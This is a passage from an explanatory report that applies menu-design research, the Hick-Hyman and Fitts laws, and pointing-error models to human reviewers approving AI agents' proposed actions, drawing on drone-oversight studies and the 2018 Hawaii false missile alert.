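In *depth vs breadth of hierarchical menu*, each participant saw a goal, such as a number, and touched the screen to start. After a one-second blank, a tone sounded and blue and red stripes filled the screen. The blue stripes showed the limits of successive ranges, and the participant touched the stripe between the two limits that enclosed the goal. Each new screen divided the chosen range further, until the last screen listed individual numbers or words. A second display showed the goal throughout, so participants didn't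 have to remember it. Every participant used all four breadths, with two sessions for each on separate days.

Landauer and Nachbar fitted the average time per screen with

*T* = *k* + *c* log *b*

where *b* is the number of options and *k* and *c* are constants. The logarithmic curve matched the measured times well. Because each screen also had a constant cost, fewer screens meant a shorter total, and the menu with 16 options per screen was the fastest for both numbers and words.

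The fitted equation explains the size of the advantage. All four menus required 12 bits of choice in total, but the total time included the constant *k* twelve times in the deepest menu and three times in the shallowest. Timing on each screen began at the tone, so it excluded the blank second before it. Counting those seconds would have added 12 seconds to the deepest menu and 3 to the shallowest, giving breadth an even larger advantage.

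Responses became slightly slower as people went deeper into the menu, perhaps because narrower ranges were harder to tell apart. The last response was much faster than the earlier ones, probably because recognising the goal is easier than working out which range it falls in. The derivation above assumes that time per level depends only on breadth, so both effects would cause small errors in its predictions.

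The experiment is good evidence that broad menus are faster when the options are in a familiar order. It is weaker evidence for the Hick-Hyman law, because the researchers made the stripes narrower as they added options. According to Fitts's law, narrower targets take longer to hit, and in this design the added pointing time also grew with the logarithm of the number of options. A single fitted slope can't separate the increase in choosing time from the increase in pointing time. Liu and colleagues class the task as visual search, like looking up a name in an alphabetical list.

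It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary menus. People know that 2,700 comes between 2,000 and 3,000, but few can be sure whether an agent's network settings are under "Permissions" or "Connections". Landauer and Nachbar noted that the logarithmic function favours breadth, but that other functions might not. Liu and colleagues quote a design text that cites the experiment in support of tree-shaped menus, although the experiment's results favoured making the tree as shallow as possible.

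### From searching to choosing

Landauer and Nachbar's participants could use numerical or alphabetical order from the first trial, but in most menus people have to learn where the items are. The 2007 model by Cockburn, Gutwin and Greenberg describes how users move from searching to choosing as they learn, and it predicts selection time separately for each item.

For a beginner, the time to find an item grows in proportion to the number of items in the menu, *n*:

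search time = *a*s + *b*s × *n*

For an expert, the time depends on how often the user needs that item. If *p* is the item's share of all selections,

choice time = *a*c + *b*c × log2(1/*p*)

Averaged over the whole menu, with each item weighted by its share, this gives the Hick-Hyman law in its usual form.

Pointing time follows the newer form of Fitts's law. The model assumes that the pointer stays at the top of the menu until the user has found the item, so items near the top are quicker to reach.

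An expertise value, *e*, runs from 0 for a complete beginner to 1 for a complete expert:

*e* = *L* × (1 − 1/*t*)

Here *t* is the number of times the user has selected the item, including the current time, and *L* describes how predictable the layout is. *L* is 1 if items never move and 0 if their order constantly changes. The predicted time for an item is then

*T* = (1 − *e*) × search time + *e* × choice time + pointing time

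The designer calculates a menu's average selection time by weighting each item's time by its share of selections. For a nested menu, they add up the times for each level.

The expertise equation can be applied to the 64-item example, with the same illustrative constants and a layout that never changes. If all items are equally likely, the predictions are as follows:

| Times the user has selected the item | Expertise, *e* | One list of 64 (s) | 8 by 8 (s) |
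|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The single list catches up with the nested menu at the sixth selection of an item and is faster from the seventh. (The table treats users as equally practised at both levels of the nested menu. They would learn the eight categories sooner, but this would change the times by less than a tenth of a second.) Someone who used all 64 items equally would need 384 selections to select each one six times. Most people use a few items constantly and others hardly ever, so they could be experts on part of the menu and beginners on the rest.

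If the items keep moving, as they would in a queue of actions awaiting approval, *L* is close to 0 and practice makes little difference. In the model, the user has to search such a list every time.

The model's predictions matched measured times well for a traditional menu, two split menus that moved recent or frequent items to the top, and a "morphing" menu that adapted to use. All four were linear menus, so the test didn't cover nesting. In 2009 Cockburn and Gutwin extended the model to long scrolling lists. According to Bailly, Lecolinet and Nigay, selection time in these lists grew logarithmically when users could anticipate where an item would be, and linearly when they could not.

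A model can fit average selection times well and still mispredict the times for individual items. Bailly, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2014), in *Model of Visual Search and Selection Time in Linear Menus*, point out that search time in Cockburn's model depends on menu length but not on item position. People select items near the top faster, and the shorter pointing distance explains only part of the difference. Their model therefore combines reading from the top with glances towards where the user expects the item to be. Both kinds of search improve with practice. The model fitted selection times and eye movements from an experiment with 21 people.

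The choice equation, Hick and Hyman's formula, also has a problem. It describes the average reaction time over a whole set of signals, and in *Effects of Frequency Distribution on Linear Menu Performance*, Liu, Bailly and Howes (2017) argue that nobody had validated it for single items. They had 24 people select from an unordered 12-item menu under three conditions. In one condition the items came up about equally often, and in the other two a few items came up much more often than the rest.

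Average selection time fell from 2.71 seconds in the even condition to 2.52 and 2.31 seconds in the uneven ones, as the Hick-Hyman law would predict. But the order was reversed for items that people had selected equally often, which took 2.53 seconds in the even condition and 2.82 in the most uneven one. Cockburn's model would predict the same time in both, because the items had the same share of selections and the same amount of practice. Liu, Bailly and Howes suggest that people who have to look for many different items also learn where the others are, while people who keep selecting the same few go straight to them and learn little about the rest.

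By the fifth and last block of trials, the three conditions no longer differed in average time. If practised users' choice time depended strongly on uncertainty, the uneven menus should have kept their advantage. The result is only weak evidence for a shallow slope, since each person had made just 225 selections per condition and was hardly an expert.

All the formulas for nested menus also assume that the user takes what Bailly, Lecolinet and Nigay call a straight path, without visiting any wrong submenus. Landauer and Nachbar enforced this by making participants touch the correct stripe before they could continue. In an ordinary menu, a wrong choice near the top can take the user down several extra levels and back. Dayama, Shiripour and colleagues (2020), in *Foraging-based Optimization of Menu Systems*, found that the classical method of optimising menus, which assigns each command to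 a position, fails for larger hierarchies because it doesn't account for how people navigate them.

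## How often do people choose wrongly in broad and deep menus?

In experiments, people usually open the wrong submenu more often in deep menus than in broad ones. But error rates for the same layout vary too much for depth to be the only cause.

Many of these errors are wrong turns in the menu. A reviewer looking for the step that filled report.csv might open the "Files" tab when the step is listed under "Activity". They meant to open that tab, so this isn't a slip, and they haven't judged the action yet, so it isn't a misjudgement either.

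### Sixty-four words in four layouts

*depth vs breadth of hierarchical menu* describes a 1981 experiment in which D. P. Miller arranged the same 64 nouns into four menus. Participants first studied diagrams of the menu to learn which category each word belonged to. On each trial they saw a target word for two seconds, then the first set of options, and pressed a button beside one of them. If they pressed a wrong button, the screen showed "error" and they repeated the trial later.

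| Layout | Time per choice (s) | Total time (s) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six levels of 2 | about 1 | about 6 | 7.6% |
| 4 by 4 by 4 | about 1 | about 3 | 6.6% |
| 8 by 8 | 1.3 | 2.6 | under 1% |
| One screen of 64 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.9% |

The 8-by-8 menu was both the fastest and the most accurate, so its users weren't trading accuracy for speed. The middle layouts were faster than both extremes, as the item-by-item search formula predicts.

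The test was unfair to the single screen because Miller set out the 64 words in eight columns that each mixed words from four categories, so participants were searching a list in more or less random order. They also pressed a button for the group that contained the word, not for the word itself, so the 2.9% counts only wrong choices among eight groups.

Snowberry, Parkinson and Sisson repeated the experiment in 1983 with the same words and two versions of the single screen, one with the words arranged at random and one with them grouped by category. Participants selected items by typing a two-digit code, and the researchers stopped the clock at the first digit so that the extra typing wouldn't count against deep menus. Participants were again much slower with the random screen than with the 8-by-8 menu, but they were slightly faster with the grouped screen. The Hick-Hyman law can't explain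 the difference between the two screens, because both offered the same 64 words and so the same six bits of uncertainty.

Accuracy improved with breadth too. *Age Differences and the Depth-Breadth Tradeoff* (Zaphiris, 2001) reports that error rates in this experiment rose from 4% with one level to 34% with six. The 34% rate is more than four times what Miller found with the same words and layout, so neither figure is a safe estimate for six-level menus in general.

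Snowberry and her colleagues suspected that some of the categories were confusing, so they instructed another group to avoid the errors that were common in the original test. This group made far fewer errors and was only slightly slower. Half of them continued for 128 trials and improved further, but they still didn't match the speed or accuracy of people using broader menus.

### Databases and websites

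Kiger's 1984 experiment used a simulated database of 64 information and commercial services. Twenty-two people looked for 16 targets in each of five layouts: the three nested menus from Miller's experiment, a menu of 4 options followed by 16, and a menu of 16 followed by 4. The layout changed every two trials, so nobody could get used to one. The three two-level menus took about the same time and were significantly faster than the deeper ones. The menu with six levels of two options was the slowest and produced the most errors.

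People made the fewest errors with Kiger's 4-then-16 menu, but Larson and Czerwinski (1998), in *Web Page Design*, note that it didn't differ reliably from the other two-level menus in speed or errors. Some later summaries still name it as the best. Kiger's results are a reason to avoid six levels, but they give little guidance on how to divide items between two levels.

Jacko and Salvendy (1996) came closer to separating breadth from depth by combining two breadths (2 and 8 options) with three depths (2, 3 and 6 levels). Larson and Czerwinski report that both breadth and depth affected response time, but only depth reliably affected accuracy. The menus also ranged in size from 4 bottom-level items to 262,144, but size alone is unlikely to explain the errors. Increasing the breadth from 2 options to 8 also made the menus much larger, and it had no reliable effect on accuracy.

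Larson and Czerwinski tested 19 experienced web users on three sites, each with a different layout and 512 entries from the Encarta encyclopedia. Each person did eight searches per site, for a total of 152 searches per layout. The experimenter stopped any search that lasted five minutes.

| Layout | Average time (s) | Lostness | Searches stopped at five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 by 8 | 58 | 0.63 | 9 |
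| 32 by 16 | 46 | 0.49 | 3 |
| 16 by 32 | 36 | 0.38 | 2 |

The lostness score compares the pages a person visited with the pages they needed. If the search takes *S* page views, covers *N* different pages and needs only *R*, then

lostness = √[(*N*/*S* − 1)² + (*R*/*N* − 1)²]

Someone who needs 3 pages but views 6 different ones, with 8 page views in all, has a lostness score of about 0.56. By convention, people who score above 0.5 are considered lost and those who score below 0.4 are not. The three-level site was significantly worse than the other two on both time and lostness.

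Part of that gap may come from the categories. An editor drew up a separate set for each site so that all three would seem natural. Only the 128 entries used as targets appeared on every site. Nobody tested whether the three sets of labels were equally clear.

The abandoned searches matter to designers because a reviewer can also give up. Participants had to find the entry to finish a search, but a reviewer who fails to find the evidence can still press "Yes".

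Zaphiris (2000), in *Depth Vs Breadth in the Arrangement of Web Links*, rebuilt Kiger's five layouts as websites about Cyprus and asked 17 people to answer two questions on each. The 8-by-8 site took 20.3 seconds on average, the 4-then-16 site took 21.0, and the site with six levels of two links took 36.0. Zaphiris concluded that depth increases search time, but the 16-then-4 site took 32.4 seconds, about the same as the three-level site, despite having only two levels.

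Zaphiris counted every click beyond the shortest path as an error and found no significant difference in errors between layouts. People made very few errors, and there were only 34 searches per layout, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

### The effect of hurrying

Wallace, Anderson and Shneiderman (1987), in *Time Stress Effects on Two Menu Selection Systems*, compared a broad, shallow menu (three levels of four options) with a narrow, deep one (six levels of two) among inexperienced users. They varied time pressure only through instructions, telling one group that it was imperative to finish as quickly as possible and the other to take their time.

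The people under pressure made 96% more errors and took 16% longer, according to Zaphiris. The broad menu was faster and produced fewer errors.

Wallace and her colleagues' hurried participants took longer, probably because they lost more time recovering from errors than they gained by choosing quickly. Hurrying had made Hick faster, but each of his trials ended with a single key press, whereas a person who takes a wrong turn in a nested menu has to find the way back.

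By contrast, when a reviewer under pressure approves a bad action by mistake, the agent carries it out and the prompt disappears. Hurrying can therefore save the reviewer time even when it causes errors, because somebody else may have to deal with the consequences later.

### How errors add up over several levels

If people choose wrongly at each level with probability *e*, and errors at different levels are independent, the chance of at least one error over *d* levels is

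1 − (1 − *e*)^*d*

If people choose wrongly 3% of the time at each level, and errors at different levels are independent, the chance of at least one wrong choice is 5.9% over two levels, 8.7% over three and 16.7% over six.

Wrong choices can also take longer to correct in a deep menu. In informal studies of menu-driven terminals, Hagelbarger and Thompson noticed that people who had chosen wrongly tended to return to the main menu instead of going back one level. Someone who does this after an error at the fifth level has to repeat four correct choices to get back to that level.

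The formula shows why levels matter, but real error rates vary between levels and layouts. If Miller's percentages are shares of searches that went wrong, the error rate per level works out to about 1.3% with two options, 2.3% with four and less than 0.5% with eight. People were most accurate with eight options, though two should have been easiest if errors depended only on the number of options.

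The likely reason is that some menus divide their items more clearly than others. Eight categories of eight nouns can follow distinctions that people already make, such as animals and foods. To divide the same nouns in half six times, the designer has to invent much broader categories near the top, and it is harder to guess what these contain. *depth vs breadth of hierarchical menu* raises this difference in clarity as a possible flaw in both Miller's and Snowberry's experiments. Depth may have hurt performance mainly because it forced the designer to use vague labels.

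### Ambiguous labels

In *Modeling Information Navigation*, Craig Miller and Roger Remington (2004) simulated a person looking for an item on a website. They wanted to explain why menus with eight options per screen did so well in the early experiments and so badly on Larson and Czerwinski's website.

Each link has a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it seems to lead to the target. The simulated user reads the links one at a time and opens the first with a score of at least 0.5. If a page has no promising links left, the user tries the less likely ones, with scores down to 0.1, before going back. Reading a link takes 0.25 seconds, and opening a page or going back takes 0.5 seconds.

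When every label is clear, the links that lead to the target score 1 and all others score 0. Miller and Remington made labels ambiguous by moving these scores random amounts towards the middle. At an ambiguity of 0.3, the right link passes the 0.5 threshold 90% of the time and each wrong link passes it 10%.

Even a 10% chance of misjudging each link matters on a long page, because there are many wrong links. If the links are in random order, the simulated user goes straight to the right link on the first pass about 64% of the time on a page of 8 links and 27% of the time on a page of 32. Judged by first choices alone, ambiguous labels seem to be a reason to keep menus narrow.

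The simulation gave a different answer because users take longer to recover from a wrong choice on a three-level site. After a wrong choice on a two-level site with clearly named items at the bottom, the user sees at once that the target isn't there and goes back. On a three-level site, a wrong choice at the top can lead to another in the middle, and the user then spends more time rechecking the middle-level links. With an ambiguity of 0.4, a search took about 17 link selections on the 8-by-8-by-8 site, compared with 6 on the 32-by-16 site and 3 on the 16-by-32 site.

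The simulated times for these three layouts were 62, 43 and 35 seconds, close to the 58, 46 and 36 seconds that Larson and Czerwinski measured. Miller and Remington chose the level of ambiguity that matched the measured times, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for the simulation, although one setting had to fit all three results. In simulations with clear labels, the three-level site was slightly faster than the others.

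The advantage of two levels also depended on clear names at the bottom level. When Miller and Remington made those names ambiguous too, the three-level site was the fastest at every degree of ambiguity they tried. Ambiguous bottom-level names may be closer to what a reviewer sees, since a log entry such as "Wrote report.csv" doesn't show what is in the file.

Miller and Remington then tested the main prediction on 45 students, using the catalogue of a discount department store. Each student looked for the same eight items on one of three sites. The first site had three levels, with 6 departments, about 6 categories in each and about 13 items in each category. The second left out the departments and listed all 37 categories on the first page, and the third left out the categories. The researchers had judged in advance that two of the items had clear labels at both category levels and two had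 ambiguous ones.

| Item | Labels | Three levels (s) | Two levels, 37 categories (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdbath | clear | 10.3 | 45.1 |
| Handlebar bag | clear | 27.6 | 26.2 |
| Garage remote | ambiguous | 96.0 | 63.5 |
| Tripod grill | ambiguous | 147.8 | 92.4 |

Students found the birdbath significantly faster in the three-level menu and the tripod grill significantly faster in the two-level menu. The other two differences weren't significant. Many students looked for the handlebar bag under "Hardware" before trying "Sporting Goods", so the labels leading to it were less clear than the researchers had assumed.

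People can make many wrong selections in a deep menu before they find an item. On the three-level site, students needed an average of 3.1 selections to find the birdbath, where the minimum was 3, but 19.2 to find the tripod grill. On the two-level site, they needed an average of 7.5 to find the grill.

In a second analysis, Miller and Remington sorted each student's searches by the number of clicks. Searches with the fewest clicks took 12.4 seconds with three levels and 16.6 seconds with two, while those with the most clicks took 147.4 seconds with three levels and 98.9 seconds with two. This method is partly circular, because searches with many clicks are bound to be slow, but that doesn't explain why the three-level layout was faster for easy searches and slower for hard ones.

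Ratings of the labels also predicted search times well, without any simulation. Three judges rated how likely each label seemed to lead to each item, and the average rating along the correct path accounted for 58% of the variation in average search times. Before choosing the number of levels, a team designing an approval interface could similarly ask a few reviewers which tab they would open to find a given piece of evidence.

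### Pressing the wrong button

A reviewer who has reached the right verdict can still select the wrong option. The Hick-Hyman law gives no error rate, but researchers have extended Fitts's law to predict how often people miss a target.

Wobbrock, Cutrell and colleagues (2008), in *An Error Model for Pointing Based on Fitts' Law*, started from the 4% miss rate that Fitts's law assumes. If a person moves faster than the law predicts, their aim should spread out and they should miss more often. To find out how much more often, Wobbrock and colleagues first rearranged the law to give the effective width, which a person could hit 96% of the time at their actual speed:

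*W*e = *A* / (2^((*t* − *a*)/*b*) − 1)

Here *A* is the distance to the target, *t* is the time the movement really takes, and *a* and *b* are the constants from Fitts's law. The model assumes that a person's clicks form a bell curve around the centre of the target. On such a curve, 96% of clicks land within 2.066 standard deviations of the centre, so the edge of a target of width *W* is

*z* = 2.066 × *W*/*W*e

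standard deviations away. The miss rate is the share of the curve beyond the two edges, or 1 − erf(*z*/√2), where erf is a standard function in statistics.

Sixteen people tested the model by clicking on targets in time with a metronome. The researchers first measured each person's normal speed, then set the metronome to allow between 40% and 130% of the time that Fitts's law predicted. Across 28,800 clicks, the predicted miss rates were within 3.6 percentage points of the observed ones on average.

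The model, like Fitts's law, gives target width and distance equal weight, but width had a much larger effect on actual misses. People missed 31.0% of the 16-pixel targets and 12.4% of the 64-pixel ones. When the distance fell from 512 pixels to 192, the miss rate fell only from 23.6% to 19.6%, which wasn't significant. To prevent slips, a designer should therefore make a button wider before moving it closer.

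Suppose that "Approve" and "Reject" are side by side, each 64 pixels wide, and that the reviewer's pointer starts 320 pixels to one side of the button they want. With the constants from the metronome experiment (−84 milliseconds and 225 milliseconds per bit), Fitts's law predicts a movement time of 498 milliseconds. The model gives the total miss rate but not where the misses land. If the bell curve continues past the edge of the button, however, the same calculation gives the share of clicks that hit the neighbouring button:

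| Time taken (ms) | Misses the intended button | Hits the other button, no gap | Hits the other button, 16-pixel gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 498 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 15.5% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 35.0% | 17.2% | 8.0% |

A small gap between the buttons greatly reduces wrong clicks at normal speed because most misses land close to the intended button. It helps less when the reviewer rushes. A click in the gap does nothing, so the reviewer can try again, but a click on the other button may send the invoice rows to the auditor.

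These figures are illustrations, since nobody appears to have measured slips on approval buttons in this way. Wobbrock and colleagues found that constants from ordinary pointing experiments predict errors poorly, so a design team would have to time its own users at a range of speeds. The calculation also covers only errors along the direction of movement, so it misses the sideways errors that would put a pointer coming from above on the neighbouring button. *Modeling and predicting pointing errors in two dimensions* (Wobbrock, Jansen and Shinohara, 2011) extends the approach to cases where both directions matter.

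Slips are also unlikely to explain most of the 55% unsafe approval rate that Hossain and colleagues found with the plainest prompt. Even when the buttons touch each other and the movement takes 300 milliseconds, only about 17% of clicks in the model land on the wrong button.

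## How much of a reviewer's decision time do the laws explain?

Choosing one of two to four buttons and clicking it should take about a second. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, where people approved or denied an agent's proposals, the median decision took 16.3 to 38.6 seconds, depending on the interface. The two laws therefore explain only a small part of a reviewer's time.

### Predicted and observed times

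A prediction requires constants for both laws. If each button is again 64 pixels wide and the mouse pointer starts 320 pixels away, the pointing difficulty is log2(320/64 + 1), or about 2.58 bits. With MacKenzie's constants for the mouse (230 milliseconds plus 166 milliseconds per bit), the movement takes 0.66 seconds.

For choice time, *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* describes a pilot test in which six young adults pressed whichever button a green light marked. They took about 300 milliseconds plus 31 milliseconds per bit to choose. When they had to press the button opposite the lit one, the slope rose to 68 milliseconds per bit, well below the 200 from Hick's experiment with lamps and keys. The table combines the 300-millisecond constant with the lowest and highest of these slopes, then adds the pointing time.

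| Buttons | Uncertainty (bits) | Total at 31 ms per bit (s) | Total at 200 ms per bit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.36 |

These totals leave out the time to find the right button, but that doesn't add much. *The effects of graphical interface design characteristics on human-computer interaction task efficiency* (2012) gives the time to find an item in a panel and click it as 1,264 milliseconds plus 230 milliseconds per bit of pointing difficulty. For the button above, that comes to about 1.8 seconds.

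The next table compares the 1.16-second prediction for two buttons with the median times from the approval study. The last column shows how many words a person could read in the remaining time, assuming 240 words per minute, or four per second.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time (s) | Share spent choosing and clicking | Words readable in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 | 7% | 61 |
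| Exact details of the action | 23.4 | 5% | 89 |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 38.6 | 3% | 150 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 33.2 | 3% | 128 |

All four groups in the table had to choose between approving and denying, so the laws predict nearly the same time for each. Yet people with the full log took 22.3 seconds longer than people with the short description. They must have spent that time on something other than choosing and clicking, probably reading and judging.

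Reading could account for most of it. At four words per second, 22.3 seconds is enough for about 90 words, roughly a one-sentence restriction and seven or eight short log entries, which seems about right for logs of workflows with up to twelve steps. With the short description, reading probably didn't take most of the time. If the prompt had 20 words, people would have read it in 5 seconds and spent another 10 judging, rereading or hesitating. Hossain and colleagues didn't report word counts, and file names and tool arguments are slower to read than ordinary prose, so these estimates show only that the times are plausible.

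Organising the same facts around the action's effect cut the median decision time by 5.4 seconds (95% interval 0.1 to 11.0), more than four times the predicted time for choosing and clicking. Doubling the width of the button in the example would save 0.13 seconds, and removing ten unnecessary words from the prompt would save about 2.5 seconds.

Hick measured how much information the key presses carried about the lamps, and the same measure can be applied to approvals. With the short description, reviewers approved 55% of forbidden proposals and 92% of legitimate ones, so their answers had an entropy of 0.84 bits. Knowing whether each proposal was forbidden reduces that to 0.70 bits, which means each answer carried about 0.13 bits of information about the proposal. At 16.3 seconds per decision, that is 0.008 bits per second. A slope of 200 milliseconds per bit corresponds to 5 bits per second,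 about 600 times faster. Hick had learned which key went with each lamp before he started, whereas a reviewer has to work out the right answer each time.

### The uncertainty in an approval

The prediction of 1.16 seconds treats approval and rejection as equally likely, which they rarely are. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Hyman's version of the law weights each answer by its probability:

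*H* = 0.97 × log2(1/0.97) + 0.03 × log2(1/0.03) ≈ 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 bits

A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit of information. The lopsided choice carries 0.81 bits less, which saves 0.16 seconds per prompt at 200 milliseconds per bit, or 0.03 seconds at 31 milliseconds per bit.

Hick's law correctly predicts that people respond faster when they can guess what is coming. Applied separately to approvals and rejections, as in Cockburn's menu model, it predicts that uncertainty adds 0.01 seconds to an approval and about 1 second to a rejection. The figure for rejections is probably too high. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Fitts and others in which people responded to very rare signals faster than the law predicts.

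The entropy also depends on which answers the designer counts separately. A Claude Code prompt can offer both "approve once" and "approve and stop asking". If users divided their approvals evenly between those two, the choice would carry 1.16 bits instead of 0.19, and the law would add 0.19 seconds. Users' answers to plans are less predictable than their answers to single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which gives an entropy of 0.96 bits. Hick's law therefore predicts that choosing an answer takes only about 0.15 seconds longer for a plan than for a permission prompt, although reading a ten-step plan takes much longer than reading one command.

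None of these figures measures how hard the proposals are to judge. The 97% is the share of proposals that users approve, including any harmful ones they let through. Low entropy means an observer could usually guess the user's decision, and the entropy would be lower still if users approved everything without looking.

For a reviewer who answers 200 prompts a day, the predicted saving of 0.16 seconds per prompt adds up to only 32 seconds. Reading those prompts takes nearly 17 minutes if each has 20 words. A reviewer who expects to approve can therefore save far more time by not reading than by choosing faster.

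### A drone experiment with one to six options

The closest direct test of the number of options is *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), in which 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, they watched a 40-second video alongside readings such as battery level, wind speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. Ten seconds before the video ended, a sound signaled a problem and the display highlighted the relevant readings.

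The video then disappeared and six actions came up: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it didn't recommend, which left each participant with one, two, four or all six to choose from. Each participant's number of options stayed the same throughout. In the first nine situations exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

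People with one option were faster and more accurate than each of the other groups. Between two, four and six options, there was no significant overall difference in either speed or accuracy. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, an earlier and fuller report of the same experiment, provide a statistical model of the decision times, which gives these estimates:

| Selectable actions | Uncertainty if equally likely (bits) | Round 1 (s) | Round 5 (s) | Round 9 (s) |
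|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The times are much shorter than in the approval study because the clock started only when the actions appeared, after participants had had ten seconds to study the problem. Choosing and clicking therefore make up a larger share of the total. With the button sizes and constants used above, the laws predict 1.16 seconds for two options and 1.48 seconds for six, which are 32% and 42% of the round-nine times, respectively.

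The lack of a difference between two and six options is weak evidence against the Hick-Hyman law. Going from two options to six adds log2 6 − log2 2 = 1.58 bits, which predicts an extra 0.32 seconds at 200 milliseconds per bit and 0.05 seconds at 31 milliseconds per bit. The standard errors in the model are 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of either size. The real uncertainty was probably smaller than this calculation assumes, since someone who had already decided to fly higher only had to find that button. The greyed-out actions also stayed on the screen, so all participants had six labels in front of them.

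The results don't support the law either. If uncertainty determined decision time, it should have increased more between two and six options (1.58 bits) than between one and two (1 bit). In round nine, it increased by about 0.8 seconds between one and two options and not at all after that, probably because people with one option could accept it without working out what the drone needed, while everyone else had to make a judgement. Among people with a choice, decisions took 0.10 seconds longer for each additional point on a seven-point motivation scale, so a three-point difference in motivation would go with about the same increase as the 0.32 seconds the law predicts for extra options.

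People were highly accurate with one option because the only action available was the right one. In the first nine rounds, they could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* that only the restriction to a single action improved performance, but this improvement depended on the AI never being wrong. If the AI picked the right action 70% of the time, people who always accepted its choice would save the drone 70% of the time.

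Removing some of the wrong actions helped less because the researchers gave the groups with two and four options the wrong actions that people in a previous study had chosen most often. In the first round, participants with two options were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Those with six were right about a third of the time, which was significantly worse than with two options but twice as good as guessing. By the ninth round, all three groups were right roughly 60% of the time.

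### Felt responsibility

After the crash in the last round, participants rated how responsible they felt for it. Those with one option felt less responsible than any other group. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash, could have prevented it, understood it or could have foreseen it. Felt responsibility again did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options. The number of options had no significant effect on how responsible participants held the AI's developer.

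No button could have saved the drone in that round. People with several options still felt more responsible than people with one, even though they had no more power over the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which give an overseer options but no real way to prevent harm.

Having just one option also made the task feel less demanding than having four or six. But Faas and colleagues found that people with one option felt less autonomous overall, though the difference was small after the first round and larger in later ones. They rated their work as less meaningful than people with two or six options did. Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate, by about 5 percentage points for each point on the seven-point scale. It isn't clear which caused which. Participants learned after every round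 whether they had saved the drone, so doing well may have made them feel more in control.

An approval prompt for an AI agent resembles the one-option condition in that the reviewer can accept or refuse the proposed action. But refusing in that condition meant losing the drone, whereas refusing to let an agent send report.csv to the auditor usually just delays an email. People refused the only drone action in only about 3% of decisions.

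### When the laws matter more

Choosing and pointing take up more of the decision time when a reviewer has to pick from a long list after judging the request. Suppose a company requires reviewers to select one of 32 reasons for every rejection. A reviewer who knows the list faces a five-bit choice, which adds about 1 second at 200 milliseconds per bit. One who has to read through the list would need about 4 seconds, at the 0.125 seconds per item used earlier for menus. If the reviewer instead has to pick one of 64 colleagues to pass the request to, searching an unsorted list would take about 8 seconds, half the median decision time with the plainest prompt. Alphabetical order or a search box could remove most of that time.

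Setting permission scopes, which define what an agent may read or change, can also take several clicks. If a reviewer ticks ten boxes that are 16 pixels wide and 32 pixels apart, Fitts's law predicts about 0.49 seconds per movement, or roughly 5 seconds in total. The reviewer also has to decide about each scope, so sensible defaults would save more time than larger boxes.

The laws also account for most of the decision time when a reviewer barely reads the prompt. If someone approves an unfamiliar command 1.5 seconds after it appears, choosing and clicking take up over a second, leaving enough time to read one or two words. A team could use the predicted time for choosing and clicking as a lower limit and look for approvals that come close to it. For a terminal prompt that takes a single key press, the limit would be about half a second. A fast approval can still be careful, because the reviewer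 may have studied the evidence before the prompt appeared or recognised a harmless command such as npm test at a glance.

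## Can the laws predict whether a reviewer catches a bad action?

The laws can't directly predict whether a reviewer catches a bad action, because participants in the experiments behind them always knew the right answer. A reviewer has to work out whether "Approve" or "Reject" is right before choosing it, and the number and size of the buttons don't help with that. The laws could still matter indirectly, because a reviewer who spends less time finding and selecting options may have more time to judge the action.

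### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, phones and televisions across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The state's emergency agency first described the mistake as a slip. According to Motherboard, an employee running a routine test had to choose between "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert" in a drop-down menu, and a spokesman said the operator had "selected the wrong menu option".

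The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and phone networks, found a different cause. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, told the commissioners that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recording to the three officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill" from the script for a real alert. In a written statement, the officer at the terminal reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". Two minutes after the drill began, the officer picked the template for a live alert from the menu. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes".

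The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said in January that investigators couldn't fully assess the claim. The FCC accepted it in its final report, which stated that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

If so, the alert was a misjudgement rather than a slip, and a shorter menu or a wider gap between the two templates would not have prevented it. The confirmation prompt didn't help either, because it used the same wording for tests and live alerts and didn't show the message again.

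The other officers had understood that this was a drill, and McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer to sign off would have prevented the alert. The agency has since introduced that rule. It also asked its software vendor to separate tests more clearly from live alerts, which should prevent the slip that the agency initially reported.

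### Sensitivity and criterion

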